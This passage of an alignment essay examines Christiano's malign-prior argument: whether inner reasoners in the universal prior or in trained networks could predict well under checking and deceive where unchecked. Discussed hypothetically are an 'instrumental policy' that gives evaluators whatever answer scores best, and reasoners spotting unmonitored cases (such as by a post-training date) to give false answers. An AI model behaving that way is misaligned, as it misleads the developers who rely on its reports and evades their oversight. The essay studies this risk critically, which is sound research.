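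The defender pointed out that requiring actions to be consistent with the oracle's prediction can still rule out most of them. If there are 2^100 possible actions and only two are consistent with the prediction, the prediction settles 99 of the 100 bits needed to specify the action. The critic conceded that predictions could sometimes be this informative, but wanted a mathematical model of the situation. Nobody in the discussion supplied one, so it remains unclear whether the agents could send a chosen message.

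nostalgebraist also asked who the victims would be. If everyone lives in a computable world and is trying to work out which one, would-be manipulators could become victims too. They would all do better if nobody manipulated anyone, and they could all work this out. Manipulation would then pay only if some users of the prior were too naive to reason in this way. The person making the case for the attack largely agreed, but thought that large numbers of naive users might exist somewhere.

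Another commenter basically agreed with nostalgebraist, but would have called the hypothetical confused rather than the argument wrong. This seems fair. Whether the attack works depends on how someone got access to an uncomputable prior, or on which approximation they use, and most versions of the argument leave this out.

### Charlie Steiner's calculation

Charlie Steiner, who also writes about AI alignment, had earlier suggested a scenario that avoids much of this difficulty. Suppose someone in an otherwise computable universe finds a device that computes the universal prior. The agents simulate that universe up to the moment before the device is first used. They copy the data the person is about to enter, then add whatever continuation they want the device to predict. They can do this without computing the prior.

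After the device gives its first answer, the agents can no longer simulate exactly what happens, but they can simulate what would follow from each possible answer. A program that follows one of these possibilities needs an extra bit for each bit of the answer. Direct predictors need the same extra bits, because the device's answers are effectively random for them too.

Steiner then estimated the lengths of the competing programs. A person receiving 10 million bits of sensory information per second for 80 years receives about 10^16 bits in total. Listing the state of every electron on Earth would take about 10^51 bits, so the direct predictor has to run the universe from simple laws instead. Steiner allows a few hundred bits for the universe and a few thousand for a simple kind of computer that receives the data. The program also needs a code to pick out one such computer from the similar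 ones in the universe, including those in different quantum branches. This code is probably much longer than the other parts.

The malign program needs a comparable amount of code to specify its own universe and output channel. The main difference is that it only has to pick out its target from among users of the prior, while the direct predictor has to pick it out from all similar computers. If just one person in our universe ever uses the prior, the agents need little more than a description of our universe, so their program is shorter. If every similar computer uses it, both programs need equally long code to pick out the target, and the agents lose their advantage. They could regain it if the user is unusual, for example someone who is the first to use the device and is making a decision that will affect the rest of the universe.

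Steiner concluded with about 85% confidence that the ideal predictor is untrustworthy for important decisions, though he had expected the calculation to show that the prior was not particularly malign. But he considers this mostly a curiosity, because nobody has a device that computes the universal prior. Practical methods leave out hypotheses they can't simulate, and it is hard to work out what the agents would want without running their world. Agents inside neural networks might still be a problem, but Steiner thinks this would be because planning is a useful way to solve problems, so training might produce it. His malign hypotheses, by contrast, depend on enough computing power to simulate whole universes.

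### What changed Cole Wyeth's mind

Wyeth originally thought that the universal prior represented correct reasoning. If it assigned substantial weight to being in a simulation whose operators might interfere, he thought we should take that possibility seriously too and not call it an attack. He changed his mind somewhat after conversations at an agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon University, particularly with Sam Eisenstat.

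The conversations convinced him that the ideal predictor lacks the obvious assumption that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it and runs on a physical machine. Under the universal prior, the data could just as well come from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust. A direct predictor therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data comes from a sensor attached to a robot or a brain. Agents who target only decision makers save most of those bits.

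This gives a reason for the saving g in the previous section's comparison, but Wyeth couldn't tell whether g exceeds W, the number of bits needed to specify the agents' world and output channel.

The argument also requires a lot of the agents' world and of ours. Intelligent life probably has to evolve in their world fairly early, because specifying a very late moment may take many bits. The inhabitants must care strongly about universes they can never visit, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with agents in other worlds whom they can't fully predict. Our universe should be computable, and preferably simple, or they would have to run many more simulations to include it.

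*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* discusses an argument by Wei Dai, who suggested that the agents could run a trillion simulations of our world. The large number doesn't help by itself, because specifying one simulation out of a trillion takes about 40 bits, which cancels the gain. Dai also suggested that after interfering with a simulation, the agents could abandon it and start another that matches our history so far. Some simulations would then always fit our data, however long we went without seeing interference.

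Wyeth replies that the hypothesis must also specify when the agents interfere, and few moments have short descriptions. There are only about a million programs shorter than 20 bits, so at most about one in a thousand of the first billion moments can have a description that short. As the moments with short descriptions pass without interference, the predictor should learn that it is probably not in such a simulation. But learning this could take many years, and the agents might still have some influence around important decisions. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice, and he isn't sure whether the question is relevant to AI alignment.

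## What must be true for the argument to apply to a trained network?

In two blog posts from 2020, Christiano extended his argument from the universal prior to neural networks. He wrote that fitting a network to data implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, so networks need more data and generalize in ways people wouldn't endorse. Christiano thinks this is a safety problem as well as an engineering one. If a network's prior is poor, training may be able to improve the predictions by finding an inner reasoner with a better prior. Without that possibility, the wrong prior might be only an engineering problem, because it would affect safe and unsafe systems alike.

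### Direct and indirect specification

A prior over many programs can contain a good model of the world in two ways. A direct specification is a program that predicts the data from that model. An indirect specification is a program with its own prior, which it uses to infer the model from the data. A simple example of indirect specification without agents is the language python^10, where programmers do better by first switching to a second language. Christiano finds the distinction useful, though he doesn't think the boundary is sharp.

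He expects indirect specifications to dominate for realistic data because drawing a program at random is a poor way to choose a hypothesis. A reasoner who knew nothing about our world could do better just by thinking. Setting aside hypotheses that don't explain why the reasoner exists, or under which nothing the reasoner does matters, would exclude the overwhelming majority of programs. An agent with an aim and enough time to think would make many such improvements.

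Suppose the shortest direct predictor of some data is 1,000,000 bits long and makes no errors. An inner reasoner is only 50,000 bits long, but it starts without a model of these data and loses 800,000 bits while learning one. Its length and loss total 850,000 bits, which is 150,000 fewer than the direct predictor's. If its prior were no better than the outer one, it would lose about 1,000,000 bits while learning, and its total would be about 1,050,000. The reasoner has the lower total only if its better prior saves more bits than it takes to describe the reasoner.

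Christiano made this argument for universal priors and said he thought it applied equally well to deep networks. *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* supports this by comparing a network's parameter settings to programs, as Lang does. But the analogy doesn't show that a network's prior is poor in the same way the universal prior is.

### Answering questions in plain language

Christiano's more realistic example is a network that predicts what a person called Alice will say next. The network may represent her thoughts in detail, because doing so helps it predict her words. Its developers want it to tell them in English whether Alice is happy. They can compare its predictions with what she says, but they can't check what it reports about her feelings.

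Christiano calls a fact accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that gets the checkable facts right also reports it. For example, Alice's feelings may be inaccessible even if a network that predicts her words represents them accurately. To report her feelings, the network would need extra machinery to translate its internal representation into English, which it doesn't need for predicting her words.

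Suppose the developers train the network to give correct answers where they can check and plausible, consistent answers elsewhere. An honest network would translate what it represents about Alice into an answer. Christiano also describes an "instrumental policy", which works out which answer the developers will score most highly and gives it. The two would agree on every question the developers can check. When the developers ask whether Alice is happy, the instrumental policy gives the most believable answer, whether or not it is true.

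The instrumental policy may be simpler because it applies the network's existing ability to predict people to the developers, whereas the honest policy needs the new translator. A weak network would do badly with the instrumental policy because it couldn't predict the developers' judgments. By the time the network predicts people about as well as a human can, Christiano expects the instrumental policy to score at least as well as the honest one. He calls the argument informal and thinks there is a reasonable chance of finding a way around it.

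This is indirect specification, because the network answers by reasoning about how people use language and judge answers. Christiano thinks a universal prior would very likely produce such a reasoner if people used it to answer informal questions. He has two concerns about what would follow.

One is bad generalization: the reasoner's standard for a good answer may work for checkable questions but fail on others that people care about, such as whether a plan would leave them better off. People who could get reliable answers only to checkable questions would then be at a disadvantage to an AI with a checkable goal. Christiano compares them to a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on easily measured quantities. The company would let its code become unmaintainable and use up its customers' goodwill, because the tests wouldn't detect either problem.

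Christiano's other concern is treacherous behavior. Many goals would motivate a reasoner to predict well during training, and some may be easier to specify than the goal of accurate prediction. A reasoner with one of these goals could give false answers once nobody can check them. This is the malign-prior argument in full, whereas the instrumental policy can give false answers without any aim beyond a good score. Christiano was unsure how serious either problem would be in practice, but thought there was a reasonable chance that they would cause trouble.

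### Simulated worlds are too expensive

The network version of the argument can't rely on civilizations that evolve inside a hypothesis, because a network does far too little computation to simulate them. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) counts two operations per parameter for each token. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that these are one multiplication and one addition. A network that uses 10^12 parameters for every token therefore performs about 2 × 10^12 operations for each one, or 2 × 10^17 over 100,000 tokens. Attention, which combines information from different tokens, adds to this, but even if it made the total a thousand times larger, the network would perform only 2 × 10^20 operations.

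Lloyd (2002), in *Computational Capacity of the Universe*, calculated that our universe can have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations since it began. The limit follows from the amount of energy in the universe, because a physical system's energy limits how fast it can change state. Lloyd also interprets the figure as the minimum number of operations a quantum computer would need to simulate the whole universe accurately. The network's 2 × 10^17 operations fall short by a factor of about 5 × 10^102. Lloyd's operations differ from a network's multiplications and additions, but no plausible conversion would close that gap.

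Training doesn't close the gap either. Running the same network over 10^14 tokens would take about 2 × 10^26 operations, and a single prediction could use only a tiny fraction of them.

A simpler universe would take less computation to simulate. If updating one cell in the Game of Life took one operation, 2 × 10^17 operations would run a grid of a million by a million cells for 200,000 steps, leaving the network none for predicting the text. Nobody knows how large a grid would have to be for intelligent life to evolve, but this one seems much too small.

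But a limit on computation also excludes the most obvious direct predictor, an exact simulation of our universe. Commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* discussed a predictor that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. Lucius Bushnaq (2025) shows in *From SLT to AIT NN generalisation out of distribution* that the ideal predictor's bound on total loss still holds for such a predictor, relative to the programs it considers.

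One commenter pointed out that the true laws of physics would usually take too long to run, so the search would have to find something else that worked, which might well be a better and more efficient method of induction with a sensible prior. The commenter who favored the limited predictor answered that most of science also relies on approximations that take little computation. They added that the shortest way to write a particular predictor is almost never a general method of induction that runs it. The first commenter replied that a moderately complex world can easily take longer to describe than a method of induction.

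Both of these claims about length can be true. Adding a reasoner to a finished predictor only makes the program longer. But if the reasoner can learn the predictor from the data, as in the example with the 50,000-bit reasoner, the program doesn't need to include the predictor. The disadvantage is that the reasoner makes errors while it learns.

A network's inner reasoner would also have to learn within a single document. The ideal predictor's hypotheses can use the whole history of the data, but a language model normally carries nothing from one training document to the next except the changes to its weights. If a fact helps in many documents, storing it in the weights may be more efficient than working it out every time. A reasoner would therefore help most with material that is new in each document, such as an unfamiliar puzzle. The total savings could still be large, since ten bits saved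 on each of a billion documents add up to ten billion bits.

### The premises for a network

Without simulated worlds, the argument needs a compact inner reasoner that fits in the network and runs within its computing budget. For such a reasoner to make the network a deceptive predictor, all of the following must be true:

1. The network can represent an inner reasoner that predicts well.
2. Training's preferences make this reasoner cheaper than an equally accurate direct predictor.
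3. Gradient descent can reach it through a series of small updates.
4. The reasoner can recognize unchecked cases.
5. It has an aim that leads it to depart from the truth in those cases.

The ideal predictor can represent an inner reasoner without any further assumptions, because it considers every program. A network has a limited number of parameters and layers, but the premise that it can also represent an inner reasoner is probably the easiest to support. A planner that examined a million options, using a billion operations on each, would use 10^15 operations, or half a percent of the computation available for 100,000 tokens. The main difficulty is that each token passes through a fixed number of layers, so a long chain of reasoning must continue across many tokens. During training on existing text, the network can't write notes to itself, although it can reuse its internal results from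 earlier tokens.

The premise about complexity is uncertain even for the ideal predictor, since nobody has shown that targeting important decisions saves more bits than it takes to specify the agents' world. But the ideal predictor at least has an exact measure of complexity, which is program length. A network has no equally clear measure. What it learns easily depends on its inductive bias, so a proof that the reasoner has a shorter program would not be enough. We would also need evidence that training favors short programs, or evidence about how easily a network would learn the reasoner given its actual inductive bias.

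The premise about reachability holds automatically for the ideal predictor because it doesn't have to search for hypotheses. Gradient descent has to build the reasoner gradually, and a partly built planner may predict no better than no planner at all. Evolution is the usual example of a simple search process that produced reasoners with their own goals through small changes. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* describes how natural selection favored reproductive success but produced humans, who can pursue goals that no longer reliably increase it. But evolution selected animals for how they behaved over a lifetime, while training scores a predictor on one token at a time, so the example gives limited support for the argument about networks.

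Agents in the ideal case have a lot of time to work out when someone will rely on an unchecked prediction, although nostalgebraist doubts that they could do it. A network's reasoner would have to recognize unchecked cases from its input and what training has stored in its weights. It would get little direct practice at this, because ordinary training on text scores every prediction. It might use general knowledge about how people train and use predictors, or a clue such as a date later than any in its training data. If it mistook a training example for an unchecked case, its false prediction would increase the loss, and gradient descent would adjust the weights that produced it.

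In the ideal case, the agents get their aims from evolution in the simulated world, but in a network, training would have to produce the aim. Christiano's point that many goals favor good prediction makes this more plausible, but one of those goals is accurate prediction itself, and a reasoner with that goal has no reason to deceive anyone. A reasoner might also have no goal beyond solving the problem in front of it. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that training would select an aim about the world beyond the current prediction.

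If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%. Bad generalization requires fewer premises, because an inner reasoner that gives whatever answer people will accept doesn't need to recognize unchecked cases or have any further aim. The network only has to be able to represent that reasoner using few enough resources, and training has to be able to reach it. Evidence against hidden aims therefore wouldn't rule out such a reasoner.

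### Would an efficient predictor leave room for a better one?

Christiano's argument about networks requires that something inside the outer process could predict better than the process itself does. In the debate about the ideal predictor, he conceded that a system with limited resources is using them badly if it runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself. A predictor that made the best possible use of its resources would therefore seem unable to contain a better one.

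Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explored this idea in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (February 2017). "Daemon" is an older word for an unwanted agent that arises inside an optimization process. Taylor imagined an agent that wants to design a rocket to Neptune. It can work on the design itself, or simulate an alien civilization and ask the aliens for one. The aliens' rocket might reach Neptune but contain robots that serve the aliens' goals. Taylor found it odd that the agent could do better by thinking about aliens who think about rockets than by thinking about rockets directly. Since the agent runs the simulation, it should be able to learn whatever the aliens know. In her mathematical model, an agent that has all the aliens' information ignores their advice and picks the best design for itself, so they can't manipulate it.

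The result changes if the agent can't extract that information. Taylor supposes that a design works only if its hash starts with 100 zeros. Hashing scrambles a string in a way that is hard to reverse. The agent can check any design with a single calculation, but finding one that works by trial and error would take about 2^100 attempts. The aliens already know a treacherous design that works and offer it to the agent, which accepts because it cares more about reaching Neptune than about avoiding treachery.

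Gradient descent seems closer to the agent that can only check. Neither the loss nor the gradient provides a general way to extract what an inner reasoner has worked out and use it without the reasoner. A commenter on Taylor's post described a similar case, in which an exact method takes 2^n steps and a partly understood approximation takes n^2 steps but has a small, unknown bias. For n = 100, the exact method takes about 10^30 steps and the approximation takes 10,000. Someone who couldn't run the exact method might use the approximation without being able to remove its bias.

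Real training is not maximally efficient. Language models can often pick up a new task from a few examples in their input, while gradient descent usually needs many more to teach them the same task. Training can therefore produce a learning procedure that sometimes needs fewer examples than gradient descent, which supports Christiano's claim that a better prior can arise inside a network. But learning this way doesn't require an aim beyond predicting the next token, so the efficiency gap helps explain why a reasoner might appear but gives much less reason to expect a malign one.

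Gradient descent can also remove parts of a reasoner, because it adjusts every weight in the network. *Open question* gives the example of a reasoner that deliberates about whether to predict well and always concludes that it should. A smaller circuit could skip the deliberation and just predict well, which would also remove the possibility of deciding otherwise. Ordinary training would favor this change only if the deliberation increased the loss or took up capacity that could reduce the loss elsewhere.

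Alignment researchers have disagreed about how far the efficiency argument extends to such methods. If a network deliberately makes a false prediction, its computation must contain the information that the prediction is false. Some researchers infer that an honest network with the same knowledge should be about as easy to find. Others reply that the search process selects a network without analysing how it works. The network might contain only a simple goal and a general ability to plan, and work out its deceptive strategy afresh each time it runs. An honest network could then be harder to find if its goal took more information to specify.

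Christiano accepts that no network will use the prior we would ideally want, because networks have limited computing power and rely on many imperfect approximations. He asks only that training shouldn't be able to find a prior that predictably outperforms the network's own. If training can find one, the network's limitations don't justify its worse prior, because the network is capable of using the better one. This is why he wanted to give the system a better prior from the start.

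Twelve days after her first post, Taylor argued in *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti daemon immune system* that even maximal efficiency might not exclude inner agents. She now expected the most efficient agents to contain some and to use part of their resources to defend themselves. She compared this to cancer in whales. A cancer can take over one whale, but it can't then gather food, and it would need defenses against cancers of its own. Any animal that lives as whales do has to use resources on such defenses, so they don't put whales at a disadvantage.

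The overhead could still be large if inner agents contain further inner agents. Taylor compares this to a society in which the world, each nation, each city and each person all spend 10% more on security. Compounded over ten levels, 10% increases would multiply the total by about 2.6. One commenter thought it quite unlikely that this overhead would be severe enough to make the problem unrecoverable today. Another doubted that a well-constructed mind would develop sophisticated inner agents at all, and noted that the brain's visual system never seems to attempt a takeover. The network version of the argument requires only that training sometimes produces inner agents, so the visual system is a good counterexample only to the stronger claim that powerful optimization always does.

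## How does a network's inductive bias differ from a universal prior?

The malign-prior argument applies to networks only if training favors an inner reasoner over an equally accurate direct predictor. We can't determine this from program length, so researchers have looked for other quantities that might play the same role. One of the simplest is how often randomly chosen weights produce a given function.

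### From parameters to functions

Each setting of a network's weights gives a function, a rule that assigns an output to every possible input. Researchers call this correspondence the parameter-function map. Many settings give the same function, and some functions come from far more settings than others.

A simple artificial neuron might take two inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by its own weight, adds the results to a third number, and outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. There are 16 possible functions from two binary inputs to a binary output. If we draw the two weights and the third number at random many times, "always 0" comes up often. Fourteen of the functions will appear eventually, but two never will, including exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1.

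The prior probability of a function f, written P(f), is the fraction of random parameter draws that give f. It depends only on the architecture and on how we draw the parameters, since there has been no training yet. The universal prior is defined in a similar way, except that the random draw is a program whose bits are chosen by coin flips. In both cases, a function is more probable if more random choices lead to it. If we threw away every draw that failed to fit some training data, the remaining draws would give each function with its posterior probability under Bayes' rule, with P(f) as the prior.

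### Measuring the bias of a small network

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured P(f) for functions that take seven binary digits and return one. Such a function has 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 binary digits describes it completely, and there are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The network had ten layers of 40 neurons, each with a smooth S-shaped response called tanh. The team drew the network's weights 100 million times.

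To measure a function's complexity, they applied a method based on Lempel-Ziv compression to its 128-digit string. The method gives a low score to strings that keep repeating earlier patterns. More complex functions turned out to be exponentially rarer, roughly within the limit

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the complexity score and a and b are constants. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves a function's probability, as it does under the universal prior.

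The exact rate a at which a function's probability falls with complexity matters because the number of functions doubles with each extra bit. When a is 1, the fall in probability cancels the growth in number, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If a were 0.8, each function of complexity 100 would be 2^64 times less probable than one of complexity 20, but there are 2^80 times as many of them. Together, the functions of complexity 100 would be 2^16 (about 65,000) times as probable as those of complexity 20.

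Mingard and colleagues could adjust this rate by changing the spread of the random weights. With a standard deviation of 1, the network is close to an ordered regime, in which similar inputs stay similar from layer to layer. With a standard deviation of 8, it is in a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow. Even the chaotic network gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability, but complex functions so outnumber simple ones that its random draws were still nearly always complex. Networks of ReLU neurons, which output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise, kept almost the same bias whatever the spread.

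They then trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it got them all right, and tested it on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the 64 examples, and picking one at random would do no better than guessing. The network with the stronger simplicity bias made far fewer errors than the chaotic one when the target function was simple, but both did badly when the target was very complex. Across 1,000 training runs, the network with the stronger bias most often learned a function simpler than the target, while the chaotic one typically learned a more complex one.

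Changing the spread of the initial weights could also affect how training proceeds, so this comparison doesn't isolate the prior. Mingard and colleagues provide better evidence with a separate calculation that involves no gradient descent. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 random examples, because 0.9^64 is about 0.001. For each level of complexity, they estimated the chance of fitting the examples, using the five most accurate functions at that level, and multiplied it by the level's prior probability. The result is a Bayesian estimate of how complex the learned function should be.

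The estimate reproduced the main trends in what the trained networks learned, across three target functions and several training set sizes. Using one or 50 functions per level instead of five made little difference. The estimate predicts how complex the learned function will be, not which function a particular run will find. The image-recognition networks were too large for the full calculation, so the researchers could only confirm that errors rose as they made the networks deeper or spread the weights more widely, both of which also weakened the bias toward simplicity.

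Lempel-Ziv complexity also differs from program length. A short program can produce digits with no obvious repetition, such as the binary digits of pi. These digits have high Lempel-Ziv complexity because compression software finds no pattern in them. A malign hypothesis is likewise a short program, and it does an enormous amount of computation. A network's bias could closely match Lempel-Ziv complexity without giving such programs any special weight.

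### When the Bayesian estimate stops working

*Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis by Mingard (2025), found that the prior of a randomly initialized network generally follows Zipf's law. A function's probability is inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most probable function has a tenth of the probability of the first. For functions of seven binary digits, the most probable function would have a probability of about 1 in 89. The thesis proves that efficient learning requires a prior of this kind and finds that the universal prior approaches the same law.

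This makes the two priors similar only in how quickly probability falls with rank. Two priors could both obey Zipf's law and still rank the functions in completely different orders, with a deceptive predictor near the top of one and near the bottom of the other.

A simplified network in the same thesis shows how far the orders can differ. It corresponds exactly to disjunctive normal form, which writes a Boolean function as a list of input combinations, any of which makes the function output 1. The network's prior exponentially favors functions with short lists. Parity is the function that outputs 1 when the input contains an odd number of 1s. A very short program can compute it by flipping a digit each time it reads a 1, but for seven inputs, disjunctive normal form has to list all 64 odd combinations separately. Parity is therefore simple under the universal prior but extremely complex under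 this network's.

Parity also shows that training can struggle to find a function that the network can represent. Suppose the output depends on the parity of an unknown subset of the input bits. Elementary linear algebra can usually identify the subset from slightly more examples than there are input bits. Gradient descent has great difficulty finding it, because a partly correct subset predicts no better than chance and so provides no signal about how to improve.

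According to Mingard, gradient descent approximates Bayesian updating in wide networks, but the approximation fails when networks learn features. In a very wide network with the usual mathematical scaling, the internal representations hardly change during training, and the network mainly learns how to combine them. In feature learning, the representations change to suit the data. Mingard and colleagues had already suggested that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that training adds to the initial preference for simplicity. An inner reasoner would almost certainly have to be built from learned features, so random draws from an untrained network give limited evidence about how likely training is to produce one.

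### Counting volume instead of functions

Statistician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory takes a related approach. Because a network's weights are continuous, the theory measures the volume a solution fills in the space of possible weight settings, including nearby settings that are almost as good as the best one.

Suppose a Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over all parameter settings and updates on n tokens of text. If a setting's average loss is δ higher than the best setting's, its probability relative to the best is multiplied by e^(−nδ). Settings within about 1/n of the best loss therefore keep most of their weight relative to the best. As n grows, the volume of the region they occupy shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−λ), where λ is called the learning coefficient.

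The simplest example is a single weight w. If the loss rises with w² away from the best value, then after 10^12 tokens the surviving region extends about 10^−6 in each direction, and λ is 1/2. If the loss rises with w⁴, the solution is flatter, so the region extends about 10^−3, which is 1,000 times as far, and λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ.

The logarithm of a solution's total weight, with the sign reversed, is its free energy F, a term borrowed from physics:

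F ≈ nL + λ log n.

Here n is the number of tokens, L is the average loss per token at the best setting in the region, and λ is the learning coefficient. The logarithm is natural, so F is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Solutions with lower free energy have more weight.

Let n be 10^12, so that log n is about 27.6. Suppose a network could contain either an inner reasoner or a direct predictor, and the reasoner's λ is lower by 10. If the two have equal loss, the reasoner is favored by about 276 nats, or odds of 10^120 to 1. But if the direct predictor's loss is lower by 10^−9 nats per token, the difference over 10^12 tokens is 1,000 nats, and the direct predictor is favored by 724 nats. The two are equally favored when the direct predictor's loss is lower by about 2.8 × 10^−10 nats per token.

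If the reasoner lies by giving a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the token that actually appears, it loses about 6.9 nats. Forty such lies in a trillion tokens would erase its 276-nat advantage, but a reasoner that never lied during training would keep it.

These figures describe a Bayesian learner, and gradient descent may not respond to such small differences. Each step uses a small batch of text, where random variation would usually hide a gap of a billionth of a nat. The solution to which the formula gives more weight may therefore not be the one that training reaches.

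A lower λ also requires something more specific than many ways to write the same function. In AXRP's episode *31* (2024), the mathematician Daniel Murfet notes that scaling up any ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias, and scaling down its outgoing weights by the same factor, doesn't change the network's behavior. He considers this kind of symmetry fairly boring, because a theory built on it alone would miss the phenomena that matter. A solution gains an advantage when its weights can vary in ways its rivals' weights can't, for example when it leaves many neurons unused and their incoming weights can take almost any value.

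A function with a low λ isn't necessarily simple in any ordinary sense, because λ depends on how the architecture translates weights into behavior. Someone could design an architecture in which one very complicated function hardly changes when the weights that produce it change, and that function would have a low λ.

A more serious limitation for the malign-prior argument is that λ depends on the loss on the training distribution. Weights that affect only cases training doesn't check add nothing to λ, so an honest predictor and a deceptive one could even lie in the same region. *The RLCT =λ first-order term for in-distribution generalization error*, an online discussion, objects that the theory treats everything that survives training as one hypothesis, although some of the settings might behave very differently on other data. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues,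 2025) likewise argues that networks with the same training performance can compute their answers in essentially different ways, and concludes that ordinary testing can't provide enough assurance of safety.

The formula may not apply to the relevant amount of data, because it holds in the limit as n grows without bound for a fixed network, while developers increase n and the network's size together. *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform* describes a network with many neurons in which the leading term of the free energy comes from an integral over the distribution of the neurons, instead of being the rational number that singular learning theory predicts. Under some idealization, this holds until the number of examples becomes exponential in the number of neurons. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* recommends working with free energy and other quantities that researchers can observe,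 without assuming that this limit applies.

### The case that deep learning approximates Solomonoff induction

Lucius Bushnaq has sketched how ordinary networks might come to resemble the ideal predictor. He starts by noting that a uniform prior can favor short programs without an explicit penalty for length. Suppose every program must be 1,000 bits long and all are equally likely. A program that needs only 900 bits can end with any 100 bits of junk, so it appears in 2^100 versions, while a program that needs all 1,000 bits appears once. The shorter program therefore gets 2^100 times the weight, as it would under the universal prior.

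A network's weights might work in a similar way. A solution that uses few of them leaves the others free, so it fills more volume. Bushnaq's *From SLT to AIT*, written at the company Goodfire, turns this into a limit on a Bayesian learner's total loss. For any setting w of the network and any tolerance ε, the expected total loss over n examples is at most

(the loss of w) + nε + C(w, ε).

C is log₂(V/V_w), where V is the volume of all settings and V_w is the volume of settings whose predictions stay within ε of w's on every possible input. If V_w is 2^(−1000) times V, C is 1,000 bits. C plays the same role here as program length does in the ideal predictor's guarantee.

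The matching settings have to agree on every input, so the limit still holds when the data change, for example when a network trained on pictures of animals outdoors has to classify animals indoors. This makes the limit more relevant than λ to unchecked cases. However, it still allows a few very harmful errors, and it applies to a learner that averages over all settings.

The limit also leaves open whether C is close to the length of a program. In an early draft, *Proof idea SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq hoped to prove that Bayesian learning on transformers (the architecture behind most language models) is equivalent to Solomonoff induction over programs with limited computation. He later said the draft contained many mistakes. The finished post splits the question into two conjectures.

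A universal machine with enough memory and time can simulate a network, so switching from networks to programs should add only the length of a description of the architecture. Bushnaq guesses that something like this is true. The converse requires a network to run any program of limited size with a fixed overhead. He thinks this is false in general, because his definition of a network is broad enough to include a family of polynomials. He tried to prove it for transformers that can write out intermediate steps, which can simulate a universal machine, but didn't quite succeed.

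The difficulty comes from the neurons that a short program leaves unused when a network stores one bit of the program per neuron. Very high thresholds can switch these neurons off, and their other weights can then take many values. But the thresholds have to stay high, and the other weights have to stay small enough not to switch the neurons back on. Because of these constraints, Bushnaq kept finding that the program's length was multiplied by a factor greater than one.

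A factor of this kind wouldn't necessarily favor direct predictors. In the earlier example, a 50,000-bit reasoner loses 800,000 bits while it learns, and a 1,000,000-bit direct predictor makes no errors. If each bit of storage counted double, the reasoner's total would rise from 850,000 to 900,000 bits, while the direct predictor's would rise from 1,000,000 to 2,000,000. But a network might store a direct predictor much more compactly in its weights than a program could as text. The comparison depends on how efficiently the architecture stores each kind of solution.

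Wan and Mei claim a stronger result for language models, based on a construction that leaves out the network's own length. They prove that their approximation to the universal prior never exceeds the true value, and argue that it gets closer as the training loss falls. But the approximation can get closer and still be far too small. Suppose the universal prior gives some text a probability of 2^(−1,000), and training raises the approximation from 2^(−1,000,000) to 2^(−900,000). It is still too small by a factor of 2^899,000.

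Wan and Mei also gave language models examples of a classification task, such as spotting spam, and found that examples on which the model had been less confident helped more than those on which it had been very confident. This fits their theory, but many other accounts of learning would also predict that surprising examples are more informative. The experiment doesn't test whether the model weighs hypotheses by the lengths of their programs.

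In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the outputs of random programs run on a universal machine for a limited number of steps. This put the universal prior into the training data, so a network could reduce its loss by learning to predict as an ideal predictor would. Success would show that a network can imitate part of Solomonoff induction after special training, but not that a network trained on human text starts with the same inductive bias.

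### The case against

Discussing the experiments of Mingard and colleagues, Sterkenburg finds it interesting, and possibly significant, that some networks have a prior resembling the distribution behind a popular compression algorithm. But he sees little use in calling that prior a stand-in for the universal prior, because every computable predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length and so favors what is simple by that measure. To learn anything about networks, one has to say which measure they use and what kind of data it suits.

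He also doubts that simplicity explains why the ideal predictor works. Its guarantee comes from what he calls universal dominance: for each computable source, it gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the source gives it. No computable predictor has this property for all computable sources, so a network that shares the ideal predictor's bias toward simplicity still lacks its guarantee and doesn't necessarily have its faults.

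Two simple predictors illustrate Neth's point that computable approximations may not converge. One treats every digit as a fair coin flip, so even after a million zeros in a row it gives the next digit only a one-half probability of being zero. The other assigns probability 1 from the start to every digit being zero. Both are computable, but each assigns probability zero to something the other allows. Two computable approximations to the universal prior can differ in the same way, although less crudely. Neth points out that at least one of them must then assign some probability to further shared evidence driving them toward complete disagreement.

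This makes it hard to apply conclusions about the ideal predictor to a particular network. Universal priors converge, so we can use a fact about one to infer something about the others in the long run. But two networks can both count as approximations of the ideal predictor without converging. Even if someone proved that malign hypotheses take over the universal prior, the same conclusion might be true of one network and false of the other.

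One could try to rescue the comparison by considering only programs that run quickly. Hirahara and Nanashima construct a universal prediction method that works in a reasonable time for data from any fast random program, but they have to assume that one can usually find the length of the shortest fast program for a string without an impractical search. Few people expect this to be true, because it would make most modern cryptography insecure. A good encryption program can turn a short key into a stream of digits that no practical method can predict. The ideal predictor would learn to predict that stream after losing about as many bits as the program and key contain, while a network would continue to do no better than chance.

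The arguments that a network's inductive bias approximates a universal prior seem to show something weaker than equivalence. Networks are biased toward some simple functions, partly because simple solutions can be implemented in more ways, as is also true of programs. But nobody has shown that the two kinds of simplicity match for the solutions that matter to the malign-prior argument.

### Which differences matter for malign hypotheses?

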